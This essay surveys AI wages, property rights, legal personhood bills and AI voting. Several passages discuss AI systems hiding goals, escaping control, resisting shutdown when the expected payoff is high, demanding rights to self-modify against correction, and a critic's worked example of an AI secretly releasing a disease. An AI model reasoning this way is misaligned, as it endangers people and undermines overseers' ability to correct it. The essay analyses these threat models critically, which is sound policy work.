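The AI system is better at both research and care, but it gives up five units of research for each unit of care it produces, while the person gives up only one. Both gain if the person trades each unit of care for between one and five units of research. If they agree on three, the person gets three units of research for an hour's work instead of the one she could have produced herself, and the AI system gives up three units of research for a unit of care instead of five.

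This argument holds even if the person is bad at care. If the AI system became a thousand times better at both tasks, she would still give up less research for each unit of care than the AI system would. But the argument shows only that trade makes her better off than she would be without it, so she could still be very poor.

### What copying does to wages

The example assumes that the AI system's time is limited, but its operator can run another copy to provide care without reducing its research. An hour of care then costs only what the extra copy costs to run. Suppose that an hour of AI running time costs 2 dollars and that anyone can buy as much of it as they want. The AI system produces twenty units of care in that hour, so each unit costs 10 cents, and nobody has a reason to pay a person more. The person in the example produces one unit an hour, so she earns 10 cents an hour.

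Care is still her best choice, because research would pay her only 2 cents an hour. An hour of care earns her 10 cents, which buys five units of research, the most she could have hoped for in the earlier example. She still gains from the trade, but she earns only one dollar in a ten-hour day and has to buy food with it. AI might also make food cheaper, but food takes land and energy, and if the owners of data centres want the same land and energy, food prices could rise while wages fall.

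*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models the same pressure inside firms. A firm pays a person more than a machine's rental price only if the person has advantages over the machine that the firm values. As AI improves, people who are good at coordination move into teams of AI systems and keep their jobs, while those whose strength is production drop out of work. In the case the paper plots, the wages of both groups fall.

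Copying also limits what an AI system can earn. If anyone can run another copy for 2 dollars an hour, no copy can charge much more than that, and it needs the 2 dollars to pay for the computer it runs on. It would have the right to trade but almost nothing left to spend on its own goals, so it would lose little by attacking. This is a problem for Salib and Goldstein's proposal, in which peace depends on both sides gaining from trade. Denying AI systems a right to reproduce would not solve the problem if companies kept making copies of them. Limiting copying by companies would raise the earnings of both people and AI systems, but buyers would pay more for their work.

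### Could scarce computing power keep wages up?

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AI systems can work in parallel, but they reply that something else may still be scarce, most likely computer chips or energy. Following the economist Noah Smith, they argue that chips could then be too valuable to use on work that people can do. They imagine an AI system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It could repair its own computers, but guiding the repair robots would take computing power away from the search for primes. It would do better to hire people for the repairs and pay them with, say, the formula for a vaccine.

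In the care example, the person earns one-twentieth of the price of an hour of AI running time. She would earn 20 dollars an hour if that price were 400 dollars instead of 2. A more capable AI system could even pay her more. If it became ten times better at research but no better at care, research kept its value, and computing power were scarce, the price of running time might rise tenfold, and her wage would rise with it. If the system also became ten times better at care, her wage would stay the same.

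The scarce resource must also be one that people can do without. People don't need advanced chips to live, but they do need energy. If energy were the limit, a system that used less of it than a human worker would have no reason to hire one. Salib and Goldstein accept that the system would then have an incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They suggest that a very capable system might remove the limit by developing fusion reactors, after which chips could again become the scarce resource.

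A shortage of chips might not last. If an hour of computing sold for 400 dollars and cost 2 dollars to provide, chipmakers would want to build more factories, and AI systems could help build them. Wages would then drift back towards 10 cents unless something kept production down. The shortage could still be useful if it lasted for decades, but it is a weak basis for permanent peace.

People may also remain better than AI at some jobs outright. Salib and Goldstein mention delicate manual work and tasks for which training data is hard to get. They add, more speculatively, that systems trained on human writing might prefer to have people do certain things. They expect such advantages to run out eventually. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also gives people a role in checking the work of AI systems and in handling situations so unfamiliar that nobody can estimate the odds. But it calls the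 human advantage "strictly provisional", because AI systems that can simulate the physical world may learn these skills too.

Part of this disagreement is over what economists call the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one kind of work can replace another. According to *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025), human wages fall relative to those of AI if the elasticity is above one. If it is below one, human and AI work complement each other, and more AI can hold human wages steady or raise them. Nobody knows whether the elasticity will be above or below one, and it may differ from job to job.

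*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that human wages fall to zero once AI has fully replaced human labour. This does not follow from the paper's wage formula, because in a standard version of that formula the few people still working become more valuable as their numbers fall. The paper gets zero wages by also assuming that firms can do without human workers entirely, which is the point in dispute.

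Salib and Goldstein also find hope in the Baumol effect, in which some industries become much more efficient and the slower ones can take up a larger share of the economy. This happened in the twentieth century, when the shares of farming and manufacturing shrank. It would help people if the slower industries were the ones that still needed them. People could also keep hiring each other for work on which AI was too expensive to use, but there would be very little such work if AI cost 2 dollars an hour. The economist Tyler Cowen is more optimistic in *Human life in a post AGI world talk*. He expects comparative advantage to preserve many jobs while people enjoy more leisure.

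### Living on capital and taxes

People might not need wages if they owned the machines. In the care example, the 2 dollars an hour for running the AI system could go to a human who owns the computer or the power station. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, thinks people could live entirely on such income. In the arrangement he described in episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), AI systems would own themselves and earn wages, while people kept their land, shares and companies.

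Many people own little capital. *Let them eat Nvidia chips* reviews an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Philip Trammell, who argue that capital could become a true substitute for labour just as the best AI investments move into private companies that ordinary people cannot buy into. Humanity as a whole might then be rich while most people had neither wages nor dividends. A government could tax AI systems or their owners and pay everybody an income.

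Dividends and taxes would solve the wage problem but weaken the incentive for peace that Salib and Goldstein describe. An AI system that needs a person's work has to keep her alive, but if it needs only her power station, it could seize the station instead of paying rent.

Assadi answers that stealing from people would frighten other AI systems. He compares people to Alaskans, whose property he estimates at about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and divide that property among themselves, but then everyone else would wonder whose property would be taken next. In the same way, an older AI system would expect newer ones to overtake it. It would want the law to protect its savings once it could no longer earn anything, so it would have a reason to protect people's savings now.

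Daniel Filan, the host, objected that AI systems might exclude only those who produced nothing. Assadi replied that every system could expect to stop being productive one day. He asked why people could not be upgraded too, if upgrades could keep AI systems useful for ever. Filan answered that AI systems would probably be much easier to upgrade, and Assadi then raised the possibility of digital copies of human minds. Assadi's argument is strongest if progress continues and old systems outlive their usefulness. It is weaker if AI systems can keep up by upgrading themselves, or if they can agree to rob only humans.

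Assadi also cites Russia after the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and Moscow and Petrograd lost nearly 60 per cent of their people. A civil war was under way, so confiscation does not explain the whole decline. The Bolsheviks also still needed the work of the people whose property they seized, whereas AI systems that robbed idle shareholders would not need theirs.

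### Barnett's case for AI freedom

Matthew Barnett makes a wider case in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He expects AI systems with their own goals to appear before any system can take over the world. These systems would probably try to escape or ask for freedom. The usual response in AI safety research is tighter control, which gives them a reason to hide their goals and find better ways to escape. If they could own themselves and make contracts, they could pursue their goals openly.

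Barnett's example is a system of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. Theft or violence could get it switched off, and then it would get no paperclips. If the law lets it work and buy them, it does better by obeying. He thinks this policy would do little harm if AI turned out to be well aligned, because such systems could give their earnings to the people they wanted to help. He does not propose to abandon control altogether. He also gives a moral reason, which Salib and Goldstein's argument does not depend on. He thinks that if satisfying preferences is what matters, it is arbitrary to put human preferences above those of an equally sophisticated AI system.

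A critic replied to the essay that deception would continue wherever the law drew the line. The paperclip system would get more paperclips with property than without it, but it might get even more by secretly releasing a disease, since AI systems do not fall ill. In the critic's example, a system expected to double its wealth if the people managing part of a contract fell sick and died, but had a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. Even if getting caught cost it everything, the crime would leave it with 1.2 times its present wealth on average. It could also demand money for not releasing the disease, and demand more later.

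Barnett answered that people with very different goals usually live together peacefully, because their institutions make crime a poor way to get what they want. He cited the political scientist James Fearon, who traces war between rational parties to bargaining failures rather than to differences in values alone. The critic thought most people also have a strong wish to fit in, which AI systems might lack.

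Barnett is right that a system with property has more to lose, and in the critic's example a greater than one-half chance of getting caught would make the crime a bad bet. But owning property does not by itself make getting caught that likely. Investigators would have to trace the disease to a system that might be better at hiding evidence than they are at finding it. Freedom for AI systems would therefore have to come with good policing, and Barnett's case is strongest for crimes that are easy to detect.

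### Patel's stake in the future

Patel worried about ownership in his essay with Trammell, and in *Give AIs a stake in the future* he looks at the legal system as a whole. He assumes that AI will outcompete people economically. People's shares, and any basic income funded by taxing AI, will then be worth something only if the present system of law and property survives. He therefore wants AI systems to have their own reasons to support that system.

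Patel thinks people will start with considerable leverage because they own the computers and the capital, and the first human-level systems will still struggle with physical work. AI systems could in theory build a separate civilisation in the desert, but they would grow faster by leasing car factories and buying electricity from people. Those that accepted human law would outcompete those that left, as long as the law was not too burdensome. He also fears that heavy regulation in large democracies could drive AI development to places with few controls and low taxes.

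Patel compares AI systems to working Americans who support the old. By his estimate, someone on a six-figure salary pays about a fifth of it in taxes that go to older people. Most would never give strangers that much voluntarily, but they pay because it is easier than becoming an outlaw or moving abroad. They might leave if the tax were 99 per cent or if the law forbade them to work. He therefore wants people to tax AI systems moderately and honour contracts with them. He also wants people to respect the systems' autonomy and wellbeing, and warns that treating them like factory-farmed animals would risk a deserved revolt.

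One weakness of the comparison is that workers expect to grow old, and many have parents who depend on the same pensions, whereas AI systems will never become human. Pensioners also vote, but people would be relying on political power long after they had lost their economic power. A critic replying to Patel pointed out that groups have rarely managed this, citing the European aristocracy as an example. Patel finds it reassuring that an American government founded in the eighteenth century can still govern Apple. The critic answered that governments have depended on human labour throughout that time, which has given them a strong reason to look after the people who supply it.

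### Law that is weaker than those it governs

All these proposals need somebody to enforce the law. A company obeys a court because the state is strong enough to seize its assets. An AI system stronger than every police force and army would obey only while obedience suited it. *Dos Capital*, an essay by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky mocking the idea that superintelligent AI would care about human property rights. Yudkowsky compares it to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. In the same essay, Oliver Habryka adds that property has not historically survived changes on this scale.

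Salib and Goldstein agree that no law would restrain an AI system that could defeat humanity with almost no losses and had no use for trade. But they think such a system would have to be extremely powerful, because it would have to win before people could destroy the chips and power stations it wanted. Even an off switch that worked only some of the time could make an attack too risky. This is a good answer for a system near the human level, because a court can deter it without being certain of winning, as long as the system has more to lose than to gain.

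Some AI systems might also support the courts. Assadi argues that weaker systems would want to protect property against stronger ones. People would benefit from that protection as long as the weaker systems continued to recognize human property.

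## The dispute over legal personhood for AI

An AI system can own property or take a customer to court only if the law treats it as a person of some kind. For a long time, the question of whether the law should do so was discussed mostly in law journals. In 2026, Argentina's government was promoting a bill to allow companies run entirely by AI, while legislators in several American states were trying to bar AI systems from ever becoming legal persons.

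### Natural and juristic persons

The law recognizes both natural persons (human beings) and juristic persons (bodies such as companies). In *The Rights Monster* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, trace the distinction to Pope Innocent IV. Commenting on church law in 1250, Innocent treated a monastery as a *persona ficta*, or fictional person. It could hold certain rights, but they differed in kind from a human being's because it had no soul.

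In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, the legal scholar Heather Alexander and the philosopher Jonathan Simon explain how human beings and companies get their status as persons. When a state issues a birth certificate, it recognizes somebody who already exists, and it cannot unmake her by withdrawing the certificate. But a state creates a company by registering it, and can dissolve it.

As a juristic person, an AI system could make contracts, own property and sue, and Salib and Goldstein hope these rights would give it a reason to keep the peace. Legislators would only have to decide whether this status was useful, as they did for companies, and they could revoke it later. As a natural person, an AI system would have rights that no state could revoke, including protection against killing, slavery and torture. Its claim to these rights would depend on what sort of being it was, so someone would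 have to determine whether it was conscious, or at least decide how to treat it while that was unknown.

English-speaking lawyers often use "legal person" for both human beings and companies, so a report that a country plans to make AI a legal person could mean giving it the legal status of either. French lawyers avoid the confusion by calling human beings *personnes physiques* and companies *personnes morales*.

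Legislators may also be able to give an AI system only the parts of personhood that solve a particular problem. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for practical reasons. American history offers some support for this view, since *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (2024) calls legal personhood a flexible and political concept that has changed over time. But flexibility also makes limits harder to maintain. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, points out that law develops by analogy, so a lawyer could argue for an AI system's rights by citing the cases that gave rights to companies.

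### Electronic personality in Europe

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots a special status as "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. Parliament was concerned about liability, fearing that nobody would be clearly at fault when a robot that made its own decisions injured someone.

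More than 150 experts in AI, robotics, ethics and related fields signed an open letter against legal personhood for AI, as Mind Matters' *Can machines be persons?* (2018) recounts. The European Parliament could only ask the Commission to propose the new status, and the Commission never did. In October 2020 Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 instead puts duties on the companies that supply and use AI systems.

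The proposal's weakness was that a robot with no money cannot compensate anybody, so somebody else would have to pay into a fund or buy insurance for it. Once the law requires insurance, the victim can collect from the insurer whether or not the robot is a legal person.

### Argentina's non-human corporation

Argentina approached the question through company law. In early June 2026, President Javier Milei and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, announced in a Financial Times article a new legal category, the "non-human corporation". AI agents or robots would own and operate it, and human shareholders would be optional. Daily Maverick columnist Steven Boykey Sidley reports that they also promised to leave AI unregulated and to attract AI firms with a low corporate tax rate.

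The bill is part of a general reform of the 1972 companies law. According to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*, the current law requires every company to consist of humans or of legal persons represented by humans. The reform would add the *sociedad automatizada*, or automated company. In the version the government sent to Congress, such a company could run its ordinary business through algorithms or AI agents and would need no employees.

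The company might not have needed a human administrator either. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* cites computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires, who found that the text allowed a board of directors made up of AI agents. The company, rather than the AI agents, would be the legal person, with its own rights, debts and assets.

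The Financial Times article is therefore puzzling, because it describes companies that AI agents own as well as run, and something that is not a legal person cannot ordinarily own shares. If the bill gives legal personality only to the company, a human or another company would have to own the shares. But that owner would usually be safe from the company's creditors, because shareholders in a limited company risk only what they have put in. A victim could sue the company and take its assets, but if those ran out, there might be no human director to pursue for misconduct.

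Sturzenegger defended the plan before a Senate committee on 24 June. He saw no reason to think such companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Senators had doubts about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The meeting ended without the committee report a bill needs to move forward (El Litoral, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The government's allies revived the debate on 11 August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*).

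That month Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that they would change the bill to require automated companies to have responsible human beings. According to iProfesional, the Senate was still discussing the bill at the start of October. A separate bill in the lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies and includes human responsibility in its title. If Bullrich's change survives, Argentina's automated companies will probably be much closer to ordinary companies with few employees.

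### Harari, Milei and the problem of punishment

The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered Milei in the Financial Times under the headline "We must not grant AI agents legal personhood". He argued that personhood would give an AI agent a master key to the financial, economic and political systems, and that nobody could be held responsible when something went wrong. A machine that breaks the law can't be punished with prison as a human executive can.

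Harari also warned that a country with such companies could become an "AI-state". He meant a human population ruled by non-human corporations, which is different from a state whose members are machines. Milei had praised the Dutch East India Company as the ancestor of the limited company. Harari replied with the example of Batavia, now Jakarta, where the company governed the inhabitants to enrich itself.

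Milei replied through the president's office that personhood would make AI agents easier to govern. Authorities could monitor a registered entity, fine it, disable it, withdraw its certification, seize its assets or dissolve it. Sidley distrusts Milei's enthusiasm for deregulation but finds this part of the argument persuasive. If an unregistered agent empties somebody's bank account, there is no one to summon or fine, and he thinks personhood would restrain AI agents.

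But most of the control over AI agents comes from registration, which doesn't require legal personhood. A government could require every agent to have a number, a responsible owner and a way to shut it down, much as it registers cars. Milei's list is also hard to reconcile with his promise to leave AI unregulated, since a government that monitors companies and withdraws their certification is regulating them.

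Harari is right that prison does not work on a machine, but a fine or a threat of dissolution might, if the AI system running the company cares about the company's money. Salib and Goldstein rely on the same effect. However, a court would be punishing the company, while the AI system that made the decision might be running a hundred others. If the court dissolved one company, the system would lose that company's assets but could go on working elsewhere. A human executive who loses his company also faces disgrace and sometimes prison, and he cannot run a hundred companies at once.

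The comparison with Batavia needs more support. The Dutch East India Company had soldiers and a charter from its government, and an automated company in Argentina would have neither. It could still gain power if it became so important to the economy that ministers were afraid to discipline it. Ordinary companies have sometimes gained power this way, and a government that competes for AI firms by promising light rules would find it hard to resist.

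Sidley also relays an example from the investor Dave Blundin, about a large asset manager with an AI adviser that is 99.9 per cent accurate. The firm will not use it in the United States for fear of lawsuits over the other 0.1 per cent. Blundin offers this as a reason for personhood, but the people who received the bad advice would still have lost their money. Personhood would help the firm mainly by moving the loss to somebody else. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, 2024) compares robot rights to corporate rights and warns that such rights could shield the firms behind AI from accountability.

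### How cheap companies defeat limited liability

Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, analyses who would bear these losses (Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). He treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and considers when owners and developers would still take enough care. One difficulty is that an AI entity costs almost nothing to create, so an owner can split a business among many companies with little money in each.

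Suppose that an owner has 10 million dollars and 100 delivery robots. Each robot has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing an accident that does 10 million dollars of harm. Extra maintenance would prevent the accident and costs 2,000 dollars a year for each robot. Since the average harm is 10,000 dollars a year for each robot, the maintenance is well worth the money. Whether the owner pays for it depends on how he arranges his companies:

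| Arrangement | Most a victim can collect | Owner's average yearly loss per robot without maintenance | Does maintenance pay for the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company with 100 robots | $10,000,000 | About $10,000 | Yes |
| 20 companies with 5 robots each | $500,000 | About $500 | No |
| 100 companies with 1 robot each | $100,000 | $100 | No |

The robots are equally dangerous in every row, but the owner has less reason to make them safe when a victim can reach only a small part of his money. Requiring each company to hold 100,000 dollars would not change these results. Even with 20 companies instead of 100, the owner avoids liability for 95 per cent of the harm.

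Human owners have also tried to limit their liability by splitting a business into many companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), New York's highest court held that spreading a taxi fleet across ten companies with two taxis each was not enough by itself to make the owner personally liable to an injured pedestrian. Taxi companies need drivers, which limits how many an owner can run, but if AI runs the business, an owner could create another thousand companies in an afternoon.

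Zucca's next difficulty is that many entities may run on the same model. An insurer can usually pay for scattered accidents out of the premiums of customers who had none. If one defect in the model made all 100 robots fail at once, the harm would come to a billion dollars, and the owner's 10 million would cover 1 per cent of it. Merging his companies would not help. The owner probably could not have found the defect, but the model's developer could have. Zucca says that under current rules developers bear only a small fraction of the harm caused by defects in their models.

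Suppose this defect has a one in a hundred chance of striking each year. The harm that the owner cannot pay for then averages 9.9 million dollars a year. A developer responsible for 5 per cent of that harm would expect to lose 495,000 dollars a year and would spend no more than that on prevention. Safety work costing 9 million dollars a year would still be worth doing, but the developer would pay for it only if made to bear at least 91 per cent of the unpaid harm. Zucca therefore concludes that developers should bear nearly all of this harm, and all of it if nobody can observe how much safety work they do.

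The 5 per cent figure comes from finance. A bank that bundles loans together and sells them to investors must keep at least 5 per cent of the risk, so that it has some reason to avoid bad loans. Zucca compares the developer to the bank and the victims to the investors, though investors, unlike victims, can look at the price before they buy. He adds that the rule serves a different purpose, and he uses it only to show how far existing practice is from what AI would require.

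Requiring companies to hold more capital may not solve the problem. Insurance regulators commonly require enough capital to survive 99.5 per cent of years. If the shared defect caused harm once in 500 years on average, the requirement could leave it out, and preventing the defect would not reduce the capital a developer had to hold. If each occurrence caused a billion dollars of harm, the average would still be 2 million dollars a year.

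Zucca would have courts add together the assets of all entities under common control. He would also make developers liable for defects in their models, require them to hold capital to cover that liability, and judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether firms stay solvent. His results come from economic theory, so they do not show how often owners would split up their companies. His remedies also assume that courts can find out who controls each entity. That may be manageable while the owners are human, but it would be harder if AI systems owned the companies and had reason to hide the connections. A developer that gives its model away might also have no money to set aside for liability.

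### American states that deny AI personhood

Some American legislatures have dealt with the question by prohibiting AI personhood.

| State | Status | What the measure does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Enacted, 2022 | Denies personhood to AI, along with animals, natural features and objects |
| North Dakota | Enacted, 2023 | Leaves AI out of the legal definition of a person |
| Utah | Enacted, 2024 | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognize AI personhood |
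| Oklahoma | Proposed, 2026 | House Bill 3546 would prohibit personhood for AI |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Proposed or enacted; the report naming them doesn't distinguish | Similar prohibitions |

The last two rows come from Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states with explicit prohibitions, so at least one more prohibition has become law.

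Cody Maynard, the Republican who introduced the Oklahoma bill, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He mentioned people who want to marry their AI companions, but much of his case was about companies avoiding responsibility. He worried that a company might blame the AI instead of paying when its self-driving car crashed, and that chatbot makers might do the same when a child came to harm.

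A ban would remove that excuse, but it would not by itself make the company liable. The injured person would still have to show that the company was negligent or that its product was defective. A ban also may not prevent an AI system from running a company, because the company is already a legal person and the AI system would not need to be one. Hoel and Aguirre write that Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, is exploring an entity similar to a limited liability company that an AI agent would run entirely. American states generally let companies from other states do business, so such an entity could probably operate in Utah without Utah recognizing any AI system as a person.

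### The case against both kinds of personhood

The Delaware proposal is one of Hoel and Aguirre's main worries. They oppose both natural and juristic personhood for AI, for different reasons.

Hoel and Aguirre argue that a natural person must have conscious experience that is unified, lasts over time and includes strong good and bad feelings. Human rights protect an individual who can suffer and who continues to exist from one day to the next. They think today's artificial neural networks are unlikely to be conscious at all, given how engineers build them, and that any consciousness the networks did have would be the wrong kind for personhood. In their view, the swarm-like nature of the leading systems makes this problem worse. One model may hold thousands of conversations at once, and it is hard to say which of them, if any, is the individual with the rights.

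This argument is stronger than a simple appeal to the difference between silicon and flesh, which Hoel and Aguirre reject, but it concerns current systems. Alexander and Simon agree that today's language models do not qualify as natural persons, but they suggest that a robot might be easier to identify as one individual if its own hardware did all its thinking, held its long-term memory and served no other system. Simon and other researchers also compared AI with the leading scientific theories of consciousness and found no obvious technical barrier to building systems with the features those theories link to consciousness. Whether such a system would feel anything is still disputed, because some scientists think consciousness requires a living brain.

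Hoel and Aguirre argue against juristic personhood on the grounds that almost any right would lead to more. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, explains that people find it much easier to see a person in an AI system than in a company, and that an AI system can argue for its own rights. It can also be copied, so even a modest right could become powerful if a million copies held it. The right to vote is the most obvious example. A machine corporation would provide a shortcut to more rights, because an AI system in charge of a company could use all at once the many rights that companies have acquired over several centuries, including the right in the United States to spend money on elections.

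The history of companies only partly supports this argument. Their rights have grown, as one would expect on a slippery slope, but after several centuries they still cannot vote or sit on juries. Hoel can reply that companies never had a voice of their own and always needed people to speak for them. The shortcut through company law seems to me to prove his point about control, whether or not the other steps on the slope follow, because a legislature that lets AI run a company without people gives it the company's existing rights without having to grant new ones.

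Hoel and Aguirre want natural persons to keep control of every AI system. They would also require AI systems to be registered and their decisions to be readable in court, so that nobody can use the systems to avoid liability. Companies could still use as much AI as they liked. Bullrich's amendment in Argentina takes a similar position.

Their most unusual recommendation is to build "qualiaphobic" AI, neural networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. People could then deny these systems personhood without worrying about wronging anyone. Like Bryson's rule against building moral subjects, this requires knowing which designs to avoid.

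### Full rights with an off switch

Several prominent critics of AI rights, including Harari, Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, fear that rights would make it harder to shut down a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon think this confuses an off switch with a kill switch. A kill switch destroys a system, while an off switch suspends it and saves its weights (the numbers set by training) and current state, so that an operator can restart it where it stopped.

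Alexander and Simon see no difficulty with juristic persons, because a state can already dissolve the companies it creates. The hard case is an AI system that the law recognizes as a natural person. They suppose that it would have a right to continuity of existence, comparable to the human right to life, which would protect it against permanent deletion and let it keep a single, lasting identity. Suspension would leave this right intact and take away only the system's liberty, which the law often restricts for public safety, as when doctors quarantine a patient or courts detain a defendant before trial. A suspended system would lose less than either, since it would not experience the confinement or grow older.

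Courts that weigh one right against another commonly look for the least restrictive measure that works, which favours suspending an AI over deleting it. Alexander and Simon also cite *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court set out how to decide what procedure the government owes someone before it takes something away. A court considers how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and whether further safeguards would reduce it, and what the government needs. Suspension causes a small, reversible loss, while the danger to the public could be enormous, which supports holding the hearing after the suspension.

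They suggest that a trusted AI system, not itself a person, could monitor AI persons and suspend any that showed signs of danger. AI persons would also promise to report dangerous changes in themselves. A board of humans and AI persons would review each suspension, and an agent the suspended system had chosen in advance would speak for it. The board could restore the system or keep it suspended, with further reviews at fixed intervals. The government might have to show at each review that no new technique could make the system safe, because a suspension that never ended would amount to deletion.

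Alexander and Simon expect the use of predictions to be the most controversial part. American law has some precedents, such as no-fly lists and statutes that keep certain sex offenders confined because of what they might do, but these are controversial too. Retraining a suspended system could be just as contentious. Alexander and Simon compare it to compulsory psychiatric treatment, and it might change the identity that the right to continuity protects.

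Alexander and Simon also argue that the guarantee could make systems more willing to accept the switch. Suppose a system values continuing to run at 100, deletion at 0, and suspension followed by a return at 80. If the switch means deletion, the system gains by resisting even if its chance of success is tiny. If the switch means suspension, and the penalty for failed resistance is deletion, it should resist only if its chance of success is above 80 per cent. But if the penalty is merely the same suspension, it loses nothing by trying. The scheme therefore needs a harsher penalty for resistance. Their proposal could include one, since they would allow long suspension, and perhaps deletion, after a trial for a grave crime.

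The value of 80 may be optimistic for a system with goals of its own. While it was suspended, its rivals could take its customers or its owner could replace it, and its goal might be out of reach by the time it resumed. Also, if a defect appeared in a million copies of one model, and each copy was a person, the board would have to hold a million hearings or treat a million persons as one.

A larger limitation is that Alexander and Simon's conditions for personhood include a robust inclination to act morally and the ability to keep promises, along with reasoning, autonomy, a lasting identity and perhaps consciousness. A badly misaligned system would probably not meet these conditions. People could then legally switch it off, but as Alexander and Simon acknowledge, the system would have no guarantee of survival and strong reason to resist. Their argument shows that giving AI systems rights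 need not prevent people from switching them off, but it helps much less with the misaligned systems that Goldstein expects to fight humans.

*Against Coercion* (2026) takes almost the opposite view, that rights should come before good values. It argues that AI systems will only pretend to share human values as long as people treat them as property, and that alignment therefore requires legal personhood. An AI system would even have the right to modify itself based on its own reasoning. This right might remove one motive for deception, but a system that already had dangerous goals could use it to protect those goals from correction. Under Alexander and Simon's scheme, by contrast, a board could order the retraining that this right would let the system refuse.

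## Citizenship, voting and social rank

A company can own land and sue its customers, but it cannot vote. An AI system with the private-law rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would be in the same position. Full membership of a society would add the right to vote, to hold public office and to live in the country, as well as a place in the population count that decides how many seats each region gets in parliament.

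States already grant the parts of membership separately. A foreign resident can live in a country for decades without voting in its national elections, and a baby is counted in her region's population many years before she can vote. A legislature could therefore grant AI systems some parts and withhold others, but even the parts that sound harmless would cause trouble.

A right of residence for an AI system would presumably mean a right to keep running on computers in the country. If the system's address were the location of those computers, an operator could move ten thousand AI residents into a closely fought constituency by renting space in a data centre there.

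The original United States Constitution set an ugly precedent for counting residents who cannot vote. It counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting seats in the House of Representatives, and the extra seats strengthened the states that held people in slavery. Counting AI systems that cannot vote would likewise give more seats to regions with large data centres, and the humans there would decide who filled those seats.

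Public office raises a different problem because a developer could retrain an AI minister the morning after the election, whereas a human minister will be much the same person as before.

### How copying breaks one person, one vote

If a country with 10 million human voters gives the vote to 100,000 AI citizens, the AIs start with 1 per cent of the electorate. If the number of AI citizens then doubles every month, it reaches 6.4 million after six months and passes 10 million during the seventh, which makes them the majority. After a year there are about 410 million, or 98 per cent of all voters.

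A shortage of computers might slow this growth, but that would only delay an AI majority. If the AI population doubled every year, it would become the majority in the seventh year, within two four-year parliamentary terms.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, observe that copying digital minds could bring about population changes within part of a human lifetime that would otherwise take centuries. By digital minds they mean machines with experiences and desires that can reason and make decisions, a narrower group than human-level AI. They point out that if such minds became a huge majority, ordinary democratic principles would give them control of the government, including welfare payments and the system of property rights. People who hoped to live on shares and land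 after losing their wages would then depend on AI voters to protect what they owned.

Copying could also make votes very cheap. If an AI system costs 2 dollars an hour to run, as in the earlier wage example, and each copy runs for only an hour on polling day, 10 million votes would cost 20 million dollars. A country could require new citizens to live there for a year before voting, and many countries already require at least that of immigrants. Each vote would then cost 17,520 dollars in running time, and 10 million would cost about 175 billion. But if the copies worked during that year and earned enough to cover their costs, the votes would be free.

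Copies of one AI system start with the same training, so giving ten thousand of them the vote may count one opinion ten thousand times. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively conclude that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the production of minds.

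### Limiting copies or changing the count

Shulman and Bostrom defend restrictions on copying by asking what people would accept for themselves. If anyone could pour garden waste into a machine and take out a baby every few minutes, some people would make enormous numbers of children they could not support, and societies would probably limit how fast anyone could reproduce. If such limits would be acceptable for humans, similar ones may be acceptable for artificial minds. This comparison is a useful check against simple prejudice, although the people making it know that they will never have to live under the limits on artificial minds.

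One possible limit is to require parents to deposit a bond that covers the needs of each child or copy before they make it. This would protect the welfare budget but do little to protect elections, because anyone with enough money could still create new voters. If the bond were 20,000 dollars, a million new voters would require 20 billion dollars in deposits, which the largest companies could afford. A poor AI citizen might not be able to afford the bond for a single descendant.

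A government could instead issue a fixed number of permits. This would cap the AI vote directly, but it would deny AIs a reproductive freedom that humans would keep. Officials who hand out the permits would also gain some control over the electorate, and a governing party would be tempted to favour developers whose systems tended to support it.

Permits would also be hard to enforce, because someone can copy a mind in secret. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to be able to monitor privately owned computers that could house such minds. They suggest an AI inspector that examines a computer, reports whether it found a crime and then discards its memory of everything else. Its code could be public so that anyone could check it. Such an inspector would help protect privacy, but a national one could not stop people from making copies abroad and bringing them in later.

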